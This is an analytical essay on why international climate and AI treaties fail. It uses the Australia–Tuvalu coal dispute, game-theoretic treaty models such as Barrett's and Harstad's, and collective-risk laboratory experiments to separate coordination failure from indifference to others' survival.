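# Why climate and technology treaties fail: coordination failure or indifference to others' survival

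## The two explanations and how to tell them apart

A treaty on a shared danger commits states to limit something they would otherwise do, because the harm crosses borders. Greenhouse gas emissions are the standard case, and dangerous artificial intelligence is a newer one. States have negotiated about the climate for more than thirty years without agreeing on cuts deep enough to meet their own temperature goals, and no treaty limits how capable or risky an AI system may be. One of the two main explanations is that states want roughly the same outcome but cannot reach it because none can trust or bind the others. The other is that some states, or the people who decide for them, care little whether people elsewhere survive. Inspectors and penalties help states that mistrust each other, but they do much less about a government that is willing to accept the harm.

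Most of the evidence comes from the climate treaties. The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992 set a general goal and created a yearly meeting, the Conference of the Parties (COP). The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission targets for developed countries only. The Paris Agreement of 2015 requires pledges from both developed and developing countries, but each government writes its own pledge, renews it every five years and faces no penalty for missing it.

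COP decisions are made by consensus, which in practice means that nobody states an objection. Depledge (2024), in *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations*, traces this to the first COP in 1995, where the parties could not agree on a voting rule. They still have not, so consensus applies by default. How far one state can veto a decision depends on who chairs the talks. Six objecting countries kept the 2009 Copenhagen Accord from formal adoption, but a year later the Mexican president of the talks overruled Bolivia, saying "consensus does not mean unanimity". A failed COP is therefore evidence about the least willing states, but only weak evidence about the typical state.

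### One refusal, six readings

Tuvalu is a Pacific state of atolls whose highest point is just under five metres above sea level, McKay reported from the region's annual summit in September 2026 (*Anthony Albanese faces climate criticism from Tuvalu and Vanuatu leaders*). That week the UN Environment Programme published a best case of 1.8 degrees of warming, well past the 1.5 degrees that Tuvalu treats as the limit of its survival. Tuvalu's climate minister, Maina Talia, wants Australia to stop opening coal mines and gas projects so that islanders can "stay in our own countries" (The Queenslander, *Pacific head rebukes Australia's focus on pre-COP costs*, 2026). Australia is the world's second-largest coal exporter and has 56 percent of the global pipeline of coal mine projects, according to figures from the campaign group 350.org (PINA, *COP31 coal ties put Australia, Türkiye under pressure*,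 2026).

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, has not agreed. When a journalist in Palau raised a new gas project and a coal mine expansion, Albanese replied that "the transition can't happen overnight" and that gas has a role in backing up renewable power, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* transcript. He usually defends his position by citing Australia's target of cutting emissions 43 percent by 2030. The Queenslander's *Australia under fire as Pacific seeks climate lifeline* (2026) reported that the target came up again at the November talks. It doesn't fully answer the request, because it covers only emissions inside Australia, and emissions from exported coal are counted in the countries that burn it.

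Albanese has given one reason for refusing, in remarks quoted by the website World Energy Data. He said that if Australia stopped exporting coal, other countries' coal would replace it, so global emissions would not fall and Australians would lose jobs and tax revenue. This could be mistrust, meaning that Australia would stop if the other exporters did but cannot count on them. It could equally be free-riding, since Australia would bear the losses from stopping while the whole world shared the benefit, so it does best to keep selling no matter what the others do. If every other large exporter quit, the replacement argument would no longer apply. A mistrustful Australia would then quit too, while a free-riding one would mine more coal to profit from the higher price.

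Or both sides may want a deal but be holding out for better terms, including on who pays for the transition. Talia told a conference in September that poorer countries cannot take on a costly transition while wealthier producers expand, according to The Point's *Australia cannot be a good Pacific neighbour while expanding fossil fuels*. Funding for adaptation is also in dispute. The Pacific Resilience Facility, a regional fund for small adaptation projects, was still 300 million US dollars short of its 500 million target in November. Australia had promised it 100 million Australian dollars and added nothing at October's preparatory meeting in Fiji and Tuvalu, according to The Queenslander's *Rain fails to dampen climate mission at pre-COP31 event* (2026).

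The case for indifference relies on statements from an earlier round. At the 2019 summit, Tuvalu's then prime minister, Enele Sopoaga, told reporters that Australia was worried about its economy, whereas "I'm concerned about saving my people in Tuvalu" (Armbruster and Newton Cain, *Trying times in Tuvalu*, 2019). Soon afterwards, Australia's deputy prime minister, Michael McCormack, complained at a business function about islanders who wanted the resources sector shut so that they could survive. He said they would survive anyway because many of them come to Australia to pick fruit, according to a recording reported in Newshub's *Pacific Islanders can survive climate change by picking Aussie fruit* (2019). He later apologised to anyone who had taken insult, according to The New Daily's *Deputy PM apologises for Pacific Islanders ‘pick our fruit’ remark* (2019).

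That sounds like indifference, but "there's no question they'll continue to survive" is also a claim of fact. Someone who believed it could care about islanders and still see no emergency, out of disbelief in the danger rather than indifference. Disbelief is a poor explanation for the present government's position. Albanese said in Palau that "the science is real" and spoke of a responsibility to future generations, and the minister for the Pacific had called islanders "fellow human beings" whose future Australians should care about, in DFAT's *Sarah Martin, Guardian Australia Podcast* (2022). Such statements are easy to make, though. Albanese also described taking climate change seriously as the "entry fee for credibility" in the Pacific, and an indifferent government with security interests there would want that credibility too.

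The last reading is that a domestic industry has captured Australia's climate policy. Nicolette Boele, an independent member of parliament, wrote that Australia lets its climate priorities be "dictated by fossil fuel interests". In that case, coal companies would win even if most Australians cared a good deal about Tuvalu. Island leaders disagree on how much there is to explain. Palau's president, Surangel Whipps, said he would not penalise oil and gas producers "because people need it", according to the Australian Museum's *The two sides to Australia's climate record in Pacific*.

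### The games behind the words

Some of these readings can be stated exactly. Suppose two parties, A and B, each choose whether to cut emissions, and whoever cuts loses 3. In the free-riding problem, each cut gives each party a benefit of 2. In the assurance problem, one cut alone achieves nothing, but two together give each party a benefit of 4, as when a danger recedes only if total cuts pass some threshold. In deadlock, A is fairly safe and gets a benefit of 1 from each cut, while B is exposed and gets 4. Each cell gives A's net gain, then B's.

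| Problem | Both cut | Only A cuts | Only B cuts | Neither cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-riding (prisoner's dilemma) | 1, 1 | −1, 2 | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Assurance (stag hunt) | 1, 1 | −3, 0 | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |
| Deadlock | −1, 5 | −2, 4 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Under free-riding, A is better off by 1 if it does not cut, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so neither cuts and both get 0, although each would get 1 if both cut. Under assurance, A wants to cut if B does and to stay out if B does not, so joint action and joint inaction can both last. A will cut only if it thinks the chance of B cutting is above three quarters, so it may stay out because it does not trust B enough.

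In Deadlock, by contrast, B cuts even alone because it gains 1 by doing so, and A prefers that outcome to an agreement under which it would lose 1. Discussions of AI also describe parties like B. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, describes the usual incentive to free-ride, in which states and companies underinvest in safety because they benefit from what others spend. It adds that a great power with enough at stake might provide some safety regardless of what others contribute.

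A bargaining problem needs its own payoff table because the parties already agree that there should be a treaty but disagree about whose draft to adopt. Suppose a treaty gives each party a benefit of 4 and costs 4 in total to carry out. Under A's draft, A pays 1 and B pays 3. B's draft reverses these shares. If they back different drafts, there is no treaty.

| | B backs A's draft | B backs B's draft |
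|---|---|---|
| **A backs A's draft** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A backs B's draft** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Either draft beats nothing for both parties, and each still has a reason to wait for the other to give in.

Writers often call free-riding, assurance and bargaining problems "coordination failures". *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan 2026), for example, applies the term to the prisoner's dilemma and to AI development. Strictly, it fits only assurance problems, where the parties want the same outcome but miss it because they lack confidence in each other. "Collective action problem" is a safer term for free-riding and assurance problems together, since in both, each party acting alone produces a result worse for all. The distinction matters because reassurance can fully solve an assurance problem but does nothing about free-riding. It also applies to treaties among nearly two hundred countries,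 though these require more complex calculations.

### Where indifference enters

The payoffs in the tables include only what each party gets for itself. The concern weight, *w*, is how much a party values a unit of benefit to the other relative to the same benefit to itself, so 0 is indifference and 1 is equal concern. In the free-riding game, A loses 1 on balance by cutting and B gains 2, so A cuts once *w* is above one half. In deadlock, A loses 2 and B gains 4, so the threshold is again one half. In the assurance game, mistrust can stop even parties with equal concern, because with *w* at 1, A still stays out if it puts the chance of B cutting below three eighths.

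The two explanations overlap, because free-riding already presupposes limited concern for others. A party that cared enough would cut emissions anyway. The explanations differ in whether the party gains from a deal. Even an entirely selfish free-rider does better under an agreement that binds everyone, so it has reason to sign one. An indifferent party in deadlock would lose from the agreement, and it doesn't care enough about the harm to the other side to change its mind. The version of the indifference explanation worth testing therefore requires both that a state would lose by cooperating and that it gives little weight to the people who would gain.

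Value disagreement of this sort, where parties agree on the facts but rank the outcomes differently, also varies in strength. A government indifferent to foreigners will build sea walls at home and ignore its neighbours' coast. One indifferent to future people will neglect its own citizens' grandchildren too, which should show in its long-lived investments at home. A government that ranks growth or power above safety will accept danger to its own living citizens. Talia's complaint about nations that "rescue their own economies" and race to accumulate wealth is closest to this last kind, and in AI it would describe a government that prefers a serious risk of disaster to coming second. All governments trade some safety for income, so the charge has to be that a government gives up too much safety for the income it gains.

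The strongest form is wanting a rival harmed, which makes *w* negative. If *w* is −1, an agreement that gives each side 1 is worth nothing to A, because the rival's gain cancels its own. If *w* is −1 for both sides, even a payment cannot help, since whatever one receives the other loses. Tuvalu's ministers do not accuse Australia of wanting Tuvalu harmed.

"A state's values" is shorthand for the values of many people, who differ. Ministers, officials, legislators and sometimes judges make the decisions, and voters influence them less directly. In 2019 Australia's negotiators had "red lines" against mentioning coal or a 1.5 degree limit, according to Vanuatu's foreign minister. A different party has governed since 2022. It professes more concern for the Pacific, but has approved 37 new, expanded or extended coal, oil and gas developments, according to the Climate Council, an Australian advocacy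 group. The High Court then ruled one mine approval in New South Wales invalid because the planning authority should have considered the emissions from coal burned after export, as PINA's *Bowen defends Australia’s climate role amid coal export concerns* (2026) reported. Since approvals continued under the new government, McCormack's attitude cannot be the whole explanation. The new government may also give little weight to Pacific islanders' survival, despite its kinder words, or it may face pressures that any Australian government would face.

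These pressures are called distributive conflict, a struggle within a country between those who gain and those who lose from a policy. Its outcome sets the country's position abroad. Suppose an emissions cut saves a country 5 in damage, spread thinly over millions of people, and costs its coal regions 3. The country gains 2, but a government that needs those regions to stay in office may focus mainly on their loss, and from abroad its behaviour looks like deadlock. In the extreme case, an industry captures the government. Ordinary voters can have a similar effect. AAP's *PM defends energy transition after Pacific criticisms* reports Albanese's argument at a Commonwealth summit in Samoa that secure energy keeps public goodwill for the transition. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) argue that domestic conflict explains climate policy without free-riding, but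 warn that the two theories often predict the same observations.

Belief disagreement is disagreement about facts or probabilities, including how large a danger is and whether a measure would work. Albanese's claim about replacement coal and McCormack's claim about survival therefore both fall into this category.

### What each explanation predicts

Since the explanations overlap so much in what governments say, the useful evidence is about how governments respond when circumstances change.

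| Explanation | Others cut more | Monitoring and penalties that bind everyone | Transfers (payment for cooperating) | Others have already committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-riding | Cuts no more, perhaps less | Accepts them, then cuts | Cuts while the money depends on it | Stays out |
| Assurance | Cuts more | Welcomes monitoring, hardly needs penalties | Needs little or nothing | Joins |
| Bargaining | Holds out for a better share | Accepts them after a deal on shares | Can settle the dispute | Takes the poorer share if nobody will reopen the terms |
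| Indifference | No change | Refuses them | Cuts if the payment exceeds its loss | Stays out |
| Belief disagreement | No change, unless it reads their cuts as news about the danger | Sees no point in them | Cuts if the payment covers the cost | Stays out until the evidence persuades it |
| Distributive conflict | No change; follows politics at home | Refuses while the losers hold power | Work if they reach the losers | Depends on who governs |

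The best test for assurance is how a country reacts when others cut emissions. Economists call actions complements if a party wants to do more when others do more, and substitutes if it wants to do less. Assurance implies that cuts are complements. But a country may also cut after others do because their spending made solar panels cheaper, so this reaction alone does not prove assurance.

Free-riding and indifference look alike on that test, but the parties' responses to penalties distinguish them. In the free-riding game, a fine above 1 for not cutting makes cutting the better choice whatever the other party does. Both parties should vote for such a fine, since it raises each one's payoff from 0 to 1. In deadlock, it would take a fine above 2 to make A cut, and A would vote against it.

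Repeated dealings can replace the fine if the parties are patient and can detect and punish cheating, a standard result that Dasdan reviews. Suppose each party stops cutting for good once it notices the other cheating. In the free-riding game, a party that cheats then gets 2 a round instead of 1 until it is discovered, and 0 from then on. If discovery takes one round, honesty is the better choice for anyone who values the next round at least half as much as the present one. If discovery takes five rounds, they must value the next round at least 0.87 times as much. Free-riders should therefore want fast inspection of every party, including themselves, and a state that refuses inspection on equal terms gives some evidence of deadlock. The evidence is weaker in military matters and AI, where a state may refuse because inspectors could also see its secrets.

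A treaty can succeed despite indifference if the countries that benefit pay the others to join. In the deadlock game A loses 2 by joining and B gains 4, so any payment between those amounts leaves both better off. The lowest payment A would accept falls as it gives more weight to B's payoff, from 2 at a weight of zero to about 1.3 at a weight of one quarter. The payment a government demands is therefore a rough measure of how much it cares about others, if one can tell when it is bluffing. But this solution requires the exposed country to be able to pay. Tuvalu could not compensate Australia for giving up its coal, and it is Australia that sends aid to Tuvalu.

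Existing treaties provide uneven evidence for these tests. Paris pledges show how governments react to one another, but because the agreement has no penalties, they reveal little about who would accept being bound. The Pacific dispute did produce something like an offer on equal terms in 2019, when the smaller island states called for an immediate global ban on new coal mines and coal-fired power plants, which would have stopped Australia's competitors from expanding too. The summit did not adopt it. Sopoaga hinted that Australia alone had blocked it, while New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, said she had never seen the text, according to SBS's *Australia splits with Pacific islands to 'water down' urgent climate warning*. If Sopoaga was right, the refusal fits deadlock slightly better than mistrust, but only slightly, because the other big coal exporters were not members of the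 forum and Australia had no reason to think they would comply.

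## What game-theoretic models of treaties predict

No court or police force can make a state sign a treaty or keep to one it has signed. Economists who model treaties therefore look for "self-enforcing" agreements, which no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Much of this work goes back to the economist Scott Barrett. His paper *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) used two models and found that when many countries share a resource, treaties can do little to improve on what the countries would have done anyway. The countries in these models are selfish, but all of them would gain from full cooperation, so the models attribute the failure to free-riding.

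### Ten countries and a treaty of four

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) uses a simple model. Suppose ten identical countries each choose whether to cut emissions by one unit. Each cut costs the country making it 3.5 and gives every country, including that one, a benefit of 1. A country that cuts alone loses 2.5, so without a treaty no country cuts. If all ten cut, each receives 10 and pays 3.5, for a net gain of 6.5.

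In Barrett's model, countries decide in stages. Each first chooses whether to sign, then the members jointly choose whatever is best for them as a group, and then the outsiders choose individually. Outsiders never cut emissions, because a cut costs a country 3.5 and brings it a benefit of only 1. Members cut only if there are at least four of them, since with three members each would pay 3.5 for a benefit of 3.

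With four members, each gains 0.5. If one left, the other three would stop cutting and the leaver would drop to 0, so nobody leaves. The six outsiders each gain 4 without cutting. An outsider that joined would gain only 1.5, so nobody joins. In general, the number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost of a cut divided by its benefit to one country.

The treaty produces a total gain of 26 out of a possible 65. Changing the cost of a cut shows why Barrett was pessimistic.

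| Cost of a cut | Members | Total gain under the treaty | Total gain if all ten cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 26 | 65 |
| 6.5 | 7 | 24.5 | 35 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

In these models, every country signs a treaty only when the treaty would make little difference. For example, with ten countries, if emissions cuts cost little and the potential gains are large, a treaty is worthwhile with only two members, so the other eight stay out.

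Agreeing that the treaty takes effect only if all ten countries sign may not stop one from refusing. If the countries kept to that rule, each would have to choose between gaining 6.5 and gaining nothing. But if one refused, the other nine would still gain 5.5 each by going ahead without it, so the country that refuses can expect them to do so.

Threats to retaliate fail for a similar reason. Suppose the game repeats and one country cheats for a round. The others could punish it by suspending their own cuts until it has made amends by cutting alone for a round. Each of them would get a payoff of 1 in that round, compared with 6.5 if they forgave the cheater immediately. They would therefore forgive, and the cheater knows this. With only four countries, punishing would still give each of them 1, but forgiving would give only 0.5, so the threat would be credible.

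Barrett also tried assuming that states always honour the treaties they sign. This makes no difference in the example, because a state that would never break a treaty can still decline to sign one. Better inspection of members would not help either, because the problem is the six countries that have not joined.

### Adding concern for others

So far each country has counted only its own costs and benefits. If each also gives the concern weight *w* to the benefits the other nine receive, a lone cut is worth 1 + 9*w* to the country that makes it. This exceeds the cost of 3.5 once *w* reaches about 0.28, and all ten countries then cut without a treaty.

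These ten countries therefore free-ride only if each values the others' benefits at less than about 28 percent of its own. For a small country whose own share of the benefit is negligible, the threshold is roughly the cost of the cut divided by its benefit to everyone else. If a government does not take a measure that would cost it 1 and bring 10 to people abroad, its concern weight *w* is probably below a tenth, though it may also doubt the figures or expect other countries to relax their own efforts in response. Refusing cheap measures is thus better evidence of indifference than refusing expensive ones, and whether a country is free-riding or indifferent depends partly on how low *w* is.

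More concern does not always produce more cuts, however. If members take each other's concern into account when they decide whether to cut, the example gives these results:

| Concern weight | Countries that cut | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 26 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 19.5 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 13 |
| 0.28 or more | 10 | 65 |

At a weight of 0.1, three members are willing to cut even though each loses 0.5, because they value what the cuts do for other countries. A fourth country stays out because the three will cut without it. Without their concern for others, the three would stop cutting if the fourth left, and that threat kept it in. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024), a survey of such models, cites a similar result by Mark Schopf that altruism can enlarge a treaty if it affects the decision to join, but can shrink it if it affects how much members cut. A small treaty is therefore weak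 evidence that its members do not care about others.

### Paying a country that gains nothing

Suppose one of the ten gains nothing from anyone's cuts and has a concern weight of 0. The others can still pay it to cut, as in the deadlock game. Its cut costs it 3.5 and is worth 9 in total to the other nine, so any payment between those amounts leaves both sides better off. Indifference alone therefore does not prevent an agreement.

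Paying the indifferent country to make the cut creates another free-riding problem. Split among the other nine countries, the lowest price it would accept is 0.39 each, but a country that paid the whole 3.5 itself would get back only 1. As with the treaty itself, some countries could gain by acting without the rest. Four payers would spend 0.875 each and come out slightly ahead, while the other five would benefit without paying. If the indifferent country held out for 6.5, it would take seven payers. When such a deal goes unfunded, the reason may be that the countries that want the cut are waiting for one another to pay.

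The prospect of payment can also raise emissions. Harstad cites work by Michael Hoel and Kerstin Schneider in which this happens because a country that expects to be paid for cooperating has less reason to commit itself beforehand.

*Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) models four countries, where pollution harms three but not the fourth. The fourth country gets a payoff of 4.50 on its own and 3.08 under full cooperation, so joining the others loses it 1.42. Its membership raises the combined payoff of the other three by about 3.0 over what they could achieve as a group of three. They could therefore compensate it and still gain, but without a payment it never wants to join a coalition that already exists.

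### How one country's cuts affect another's

In the ten-country example, a cut is worth 1 however many others have cut, so no outsider changes its behaviour when the treaty forms. This assumption is convenient but often wrong. Suppose instead that the first cut is worth 5 to every country, the second 4, the third 3, and so on. A country will cut if no more than one other has, because the next cut is worth more than the 3.5 it costs. If two others have already cut, the next cut is worth only 3, so the country stays out. Cuts are now strategic substitutes, meaning that each country gains less from cutting when others have already cut.

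Climate damage works this way if each extra degree of warming does more harm than the one before. When other countries cut emissions, a country's own next tonne then does less harm, so it has less reason to avoid emitting it. The effect can be small. In the four-country model, when two of the harmed countries form a coalition, they cut their combined emissions by 1.31 units, and the third harmed country raises its own by 0.06, offsetting about a twentieth of the cut. The country that the damage doesn't affect keeps its emissions the same. So a country that emits more when others cut is behaving like one that the damage hurts.

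Substitution gets worse over time. Harstad explains that a country that emits more now leaves more greenhouse gas in the air, which pushes other countries to cut more later. Investing less in clean energy has the same effect, because everyone expects a country without it to go on emitting. Each country therefore has a reason to emit more and invest less in clean energy now, which makes the outcome without a treaty worse than in a one-round game.

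Cuts can also be complements. *The theory of international environmental agreements* (Barrett, 2005) covers both cases. The clearest source of complements is a threshold. Suppose a disaster would cost each of the ten countries 10, and averting it takes at least eight cuts. If a country expects no others to cut, its own cut would cost 3.5 and would not avert the disaster. This is true even at *w* = 1, as in the two-party assurance game, so all ten can still do nothing.

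Concern for others reduces how much countries need to trust each other. A country's cut matters only if exactly seven others cut. A selfish country will cut if it thinks the chance of that is above 35 percent. A country that weighs others' losses equally with its own (*w* = 1) counts the 100 that all ten would lose together, so it will cut if it thinks the chance is above 3.5 percent.

An ordinary treaty also works best in this case. If the treaty takes effect only once eight countries have ratified it, nobody risks paying for a failed effort. After that, a member that left would save 3.5 and lose 10. Two countries would still free-ride, but the disaster would not happen. This depends on the countries knowing that the threshold is eight, and experimenters have tested what happens when players do not know the threshold.

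### Models that allow larger treaties

Most later models make the cost of cutting emissions rise with the depth of the cut, and their predictions are, if anything, bleaker. In the version Harstad works through, no more than three countries take part, however large the damage and however cheap the cuts. Members of a bigger coalition must each cut more, because the coalition takes more countries' benefits into account. As it grows, the amount a member would save by leaving rises faster than the amount it would lose when the others scale back their cuts.

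Real treaties often have far more members than that, which economists have called a paradox. One way to resolve it is to assume that countries think further ahead. In Barrett's model, a country thinking of leaving assumes that everyone else will stay. It could instead expect that its leaving may lead others to leave, and that nobody who leaves can return. In the ten-country example, treaties of five, six or seven members then shrink to four, because a member gets at most 3.5 inside and would get 4 outside once only four remain. A treaty of eight gives each member 4.5, and the first to leave would end up with 4 after the treaty shrank to four members, so nobody leaves. The total gain is 52, double the 26 from a treaty of four. Treaties of nine and ten still fail, because a country that leaves can count on eight others to stay.

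Small treaties can also exist side by side, and the standard models exclude this only because they assume a single coalition. Suppose four of the ten countries have signed a treaty and another four sign a separate one. Each of the second four sees its payoff rise from 4 to 4.5, and would fall back to 4 if it pulled out and its treaty collapsed. Two treaties of four bring the same total of 52. Harstad cites work by Geir Asheim and colleagues in which two agreements can leave every country better off than a single global one.

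Another way to enlarge a treaty relies on what economists call the hold-up problem. Treaties usually limit emissions and leave investment in clean energy to each country. A country that has already built wind farms can meet a tight limit more easily, so the others will press it to accept one. Countries that foresee this invest less before each round of talks. Marco Battaglini and Harstad found that this can penalize a country for staying out of a treaty. When a country stays out, the remaining members may sign only a short agreement so that they can bring it in next time. Short agreements discourage investment and keep emissions higher, which also harms the country that stayed out. For some costs of clean energy, this is enough to hold a large coalition together. But when Thomas Eichner and Gilbert Kollenbach changed the model's timing so that the hold-up problem disappeared, the coalition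 became small again.

Leaving a treaty might also carry a penalty, such as damage to a country's reputation. Grabisch and colleagues let countries join or leave one at a time, with the moves that bring the largest gains the most likely to happen. Without an exit penalty, the process always ends with two of the three harmed countries in a treaty. A penalty of 1.42 or more makes a treaty of all four countries stable, but the process reaches it only about 19 percent of the time, because the penalty does not give the untouched country a reason to join. That country becomes a member only if it happens to move first, when there is no coalition yet and joining does not lower its payoff. The others then join, and the penalty keeps it in. The rule for sharing the gains then gives it 4.50, exactly what it had alone.

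### Climate clubs

Penalties on outsiders address that gap. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed that members agree on a carbon price and put a uniform tariff on imports from all nonmember countries. He calculated that fairly small tariffs could sustain a large coalition.

In the ten-country example, staying out saves a country 2.5, so a penalty above 2.5 would bring every country in. But the size of the penalty depends on how many countries impose it. Suppose each member's tariff costs an outsider 0.6. Four members can impose a penalty of only 2.4, so the other six countries stay out, whereas six members can impose 3.6, so the other four join. The club thus turns a free-riding problem into an assurance problem, in which membership can settle at four or ten depending on whether enough countries start together.

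Tariffs also hurt the countries that impose them. Each member gains 1 if the last outsider gives in, so it has reason to accept a loss of less than 1 for a while, unless it expects the outsider to hold out. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) warned that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy, and recommended separate but linked agreements for individual gases.

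The conference draft *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* distinguishes club reciprocity from collective reciprocity. Under club reciprocity, members punish a country that cheats by withholding something from it alone, such as access to their markets. Under collective reciprocity, they can only stop cutting their own emissions, which hurts everyone. The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement rely on collective reciprocity. The ozone treaty has trade penalties, but the draft describes their use for climate as still hypothetical. Harstad thinks market access may be the only reward governments can realistically offer, since sanctions are expensive to maintain and governments rarely have the cash for large transfers.

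### Pledges that countries write themselves

The Paris Agreement instead asked less of its members. *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (Harstad 2020) models the change through the weight that other members' payoffs get in determining each country's cut. That weight is 1 in Kyoto-style talks, where countries trade concessions, and smaller when each country writes its own pledge. This bargaining weight comes from the negotiating procedure, so it is separate from the concern weight *w* and can be positive even if every government is entirely selfish.

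The largest stable treaty in this model has 1 + 2/w members, rounded down, where w is the bargaining weight. A weight of 1 gives three members, and a weight of 2/9 gives ten, which is every country in a ten-country world. One unit here is the extra cut worth making for the sake of one more country. The three members of the demanding treaty cut 2 units each, for a total of 6. The ten members of the modest treaty also cut 2 units each, because each one takes less account of any single partner but has more partners, and their total is 20. The best possible total is 90. Once every country has joined, lowering the weight further only reduces the total cut. At a weight of 0.1, the ten members would cut a total of 9 units.

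Harstad uses this to explain why governments moved from Kyoto's 37 countries with binding targets to a Paris Agreement with 195 signatories. By the 2010s more countries had become large enough emitters to matter, and fewer were willing to take part whatever the terms. To illustrate, Harstad sets the Paris weight at 1/97, the value at which the formula gives 195 members. At that weight, countries that would join either kind of treaty prefer the Paris procedure if they number 28 or fewer. Because Harstad derived the weight from the number of signatories, that number is not evidence for the model.

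Signatures are a poor measure of participation. The *Collective Reciprocity* draft compares emissions in countries that took on targets with the weighted average for similar countries that did not, and finds no distinguishable effect of Kyoto or Paris. This fits Barrett's prediction that treaties change little. Because every country made some pledge under Paris, the draft compares countries with strict pledges to countries with loose ones, so it would miss any effect the agreement had on both groups.

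### What happens when the assumptions change

Most of these models assume that every government knows what the others stand to gain, and in the pledge models the results can depend heavily on this assumption. In Harstad's earlier paper, *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (2018), any country can reject the whole set of pledges and force a delay. If countries know exactly how patient the others are, each pledges only what it would have done anyway, because it knows the others will accept. If they are unsure, each raises its pledge a little to lower the risk of rejection. A pledge that goes beyond a country's own interest may therefore reflect caution about how others will respond, without any concern for their welfare. In most other bargaining models, however, uncertainty causes delay or worse deals.

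Mistaken beliefs about the danger are more straightforwardly harmful. If the governments thought each cut was worth only 0.3 to a country, a treaty would need twelve members to be worthwhile, but there are only ten countries.

The assumption that countries are equal also matters a good deal. Suppose the total benefit of a cut is still 10, but one exposed country receives 4 of it while the other nine share the remaining 6. The exposed country now cuts without being paid, because its benefit of 4 exceeds the cost of 3.5. Each of the others would lose about 2.8 by cutting, but the exposed country gains 4 from each cut, so it is better off paying all nine to cut. All ten then cut, and the payer has nobody to free-ride on. Finus and McGinty (2015) found more generally that differences between countries can help cooperation, and can even reverse Barrett's finding that treaties achieve least where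 they matter most. But the exposed country has to be rich enough to pay, and Harstad notes that differences in what countries want often make coalitions smaller.

The models assume that each state acts as a single decision-maker pursuing its people's interests, and this is the assumption most at odds with the rest of the evidence. Suppose that a cut still costs each country 3.5, but that the losers are so well organised that governments treat the cost as 7.5. Barrett's rule then predicts a treaty of eight members instead of four, and a real gain twice as large. This forecast is hard to believe. It arises because a treaty in the model stops growing as soon as it is barely worth having, so anything that makes cuts look more expensive raises the number of members needed. If governments treat the cost as 10.5, there is no treaty at all. Every country then forgoes a real gain of 6.5, even though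 none of them mistrusts the others and the gain would go entirely to its own people.

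## Laboratory experiments on shared disasters

Experimenters choose the payoffs in a laboratory game, so they know whether a group that failed to cooperate would have gained by succeeding, whereas outsiders can only estimate what a government would gain from a treaty. Many climate experiments use some version of the collective-risk game, which the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008).

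Six anonymous players each start with €40. In each of ten rounds, they choose at the same time whether to pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, and then see what everyone paid. If the fund reaches €120 by the end, the players keep their remaining money. If it falls short, they lose that money with a probability known from the start. Players never get their contributions back. When a group succeeded, its fund went towards a newspaper advertisement about climate change, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018), which reran the game.

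Milinski's team ran ten groups at each of three levels of risk. A fair share is €2 a round, or €20 in all.

| Risk of losing the rest | Average payoff if nobody pays | Payoff if everyone pays a fair share | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

At 10 percent, a group did better by not paying, so the failures there are not evidence of mistrust or indifference. At 50 percent, paying and not paying were equally good on average. Players clearly lost by failing only at 90 percent, and half the groups still failed.

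Selfishness alone cannot explain those failures, since a selfish player also prefers €20 to €4. If players had to choose simultaneously between paying €20 and paying nothing, a selfish player should pay whenever the chance that the other five will all pay is above one ninth. But in the real game, players can also pay a little less than €20 and hope that someone else makes up the difference. The game therefore combines an assurance problem with a bargaining problem, and a failure could come from either.

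### When nobody knows where the threshold is

Real climate thresholds are not known exactly in advance. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested whether this matters with 400 students in groups of ten, without mentioning the climate to them. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, including the buyer. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, each student proposed a group total and pledged an individual amount, but neither was binding.

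With these rules, eight of ten groups reached the threshold, and the other two each failed because a single student broke a pledge. When the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded, so uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be did not lower the success rate.

Groups did much worse when the threshold was uncertain. When it could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, nine of ten groups bought too few to have any chance of avoiding the loss, and the tenth had a 7 percent chance. When both the loss and the threshold were uncertain, seven of ten groups had no chance, and the best had a 20 percent chance. All 20 groups with an uncertain threshold suffered the loss.

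Uncertainty about the threshold changes what a player gains by buying a chip. Suppose the threshold is known to be 150 and a group plans to buy exactly 150 chips. Anyone who drops a €1 chip from the plan saves €1 and loses €15. Nobody gains by cheating, so the players face an assurance problem and only have to trust one another. If the threshold is instead equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. Every chip also pays each player €0.05, so a €1 chip returns €0.20 to its buyer and €2 to the group, and players again have a reason to free-ride. If all ten students bought every chip they could, each would end up €14 better off than if nobody bought any, but a student who skipped the expensive chips would gain another €8 on average.

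Students also kept their pledges less often when the threshold was uncertain. With a known threshold, 98 percent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. With a threshold known only to lie between 100 and 200, the average pledge was slightly higher, but 82 percent bought less than they had pledged. Students said afterwards that they had used their proposals to motivate others.

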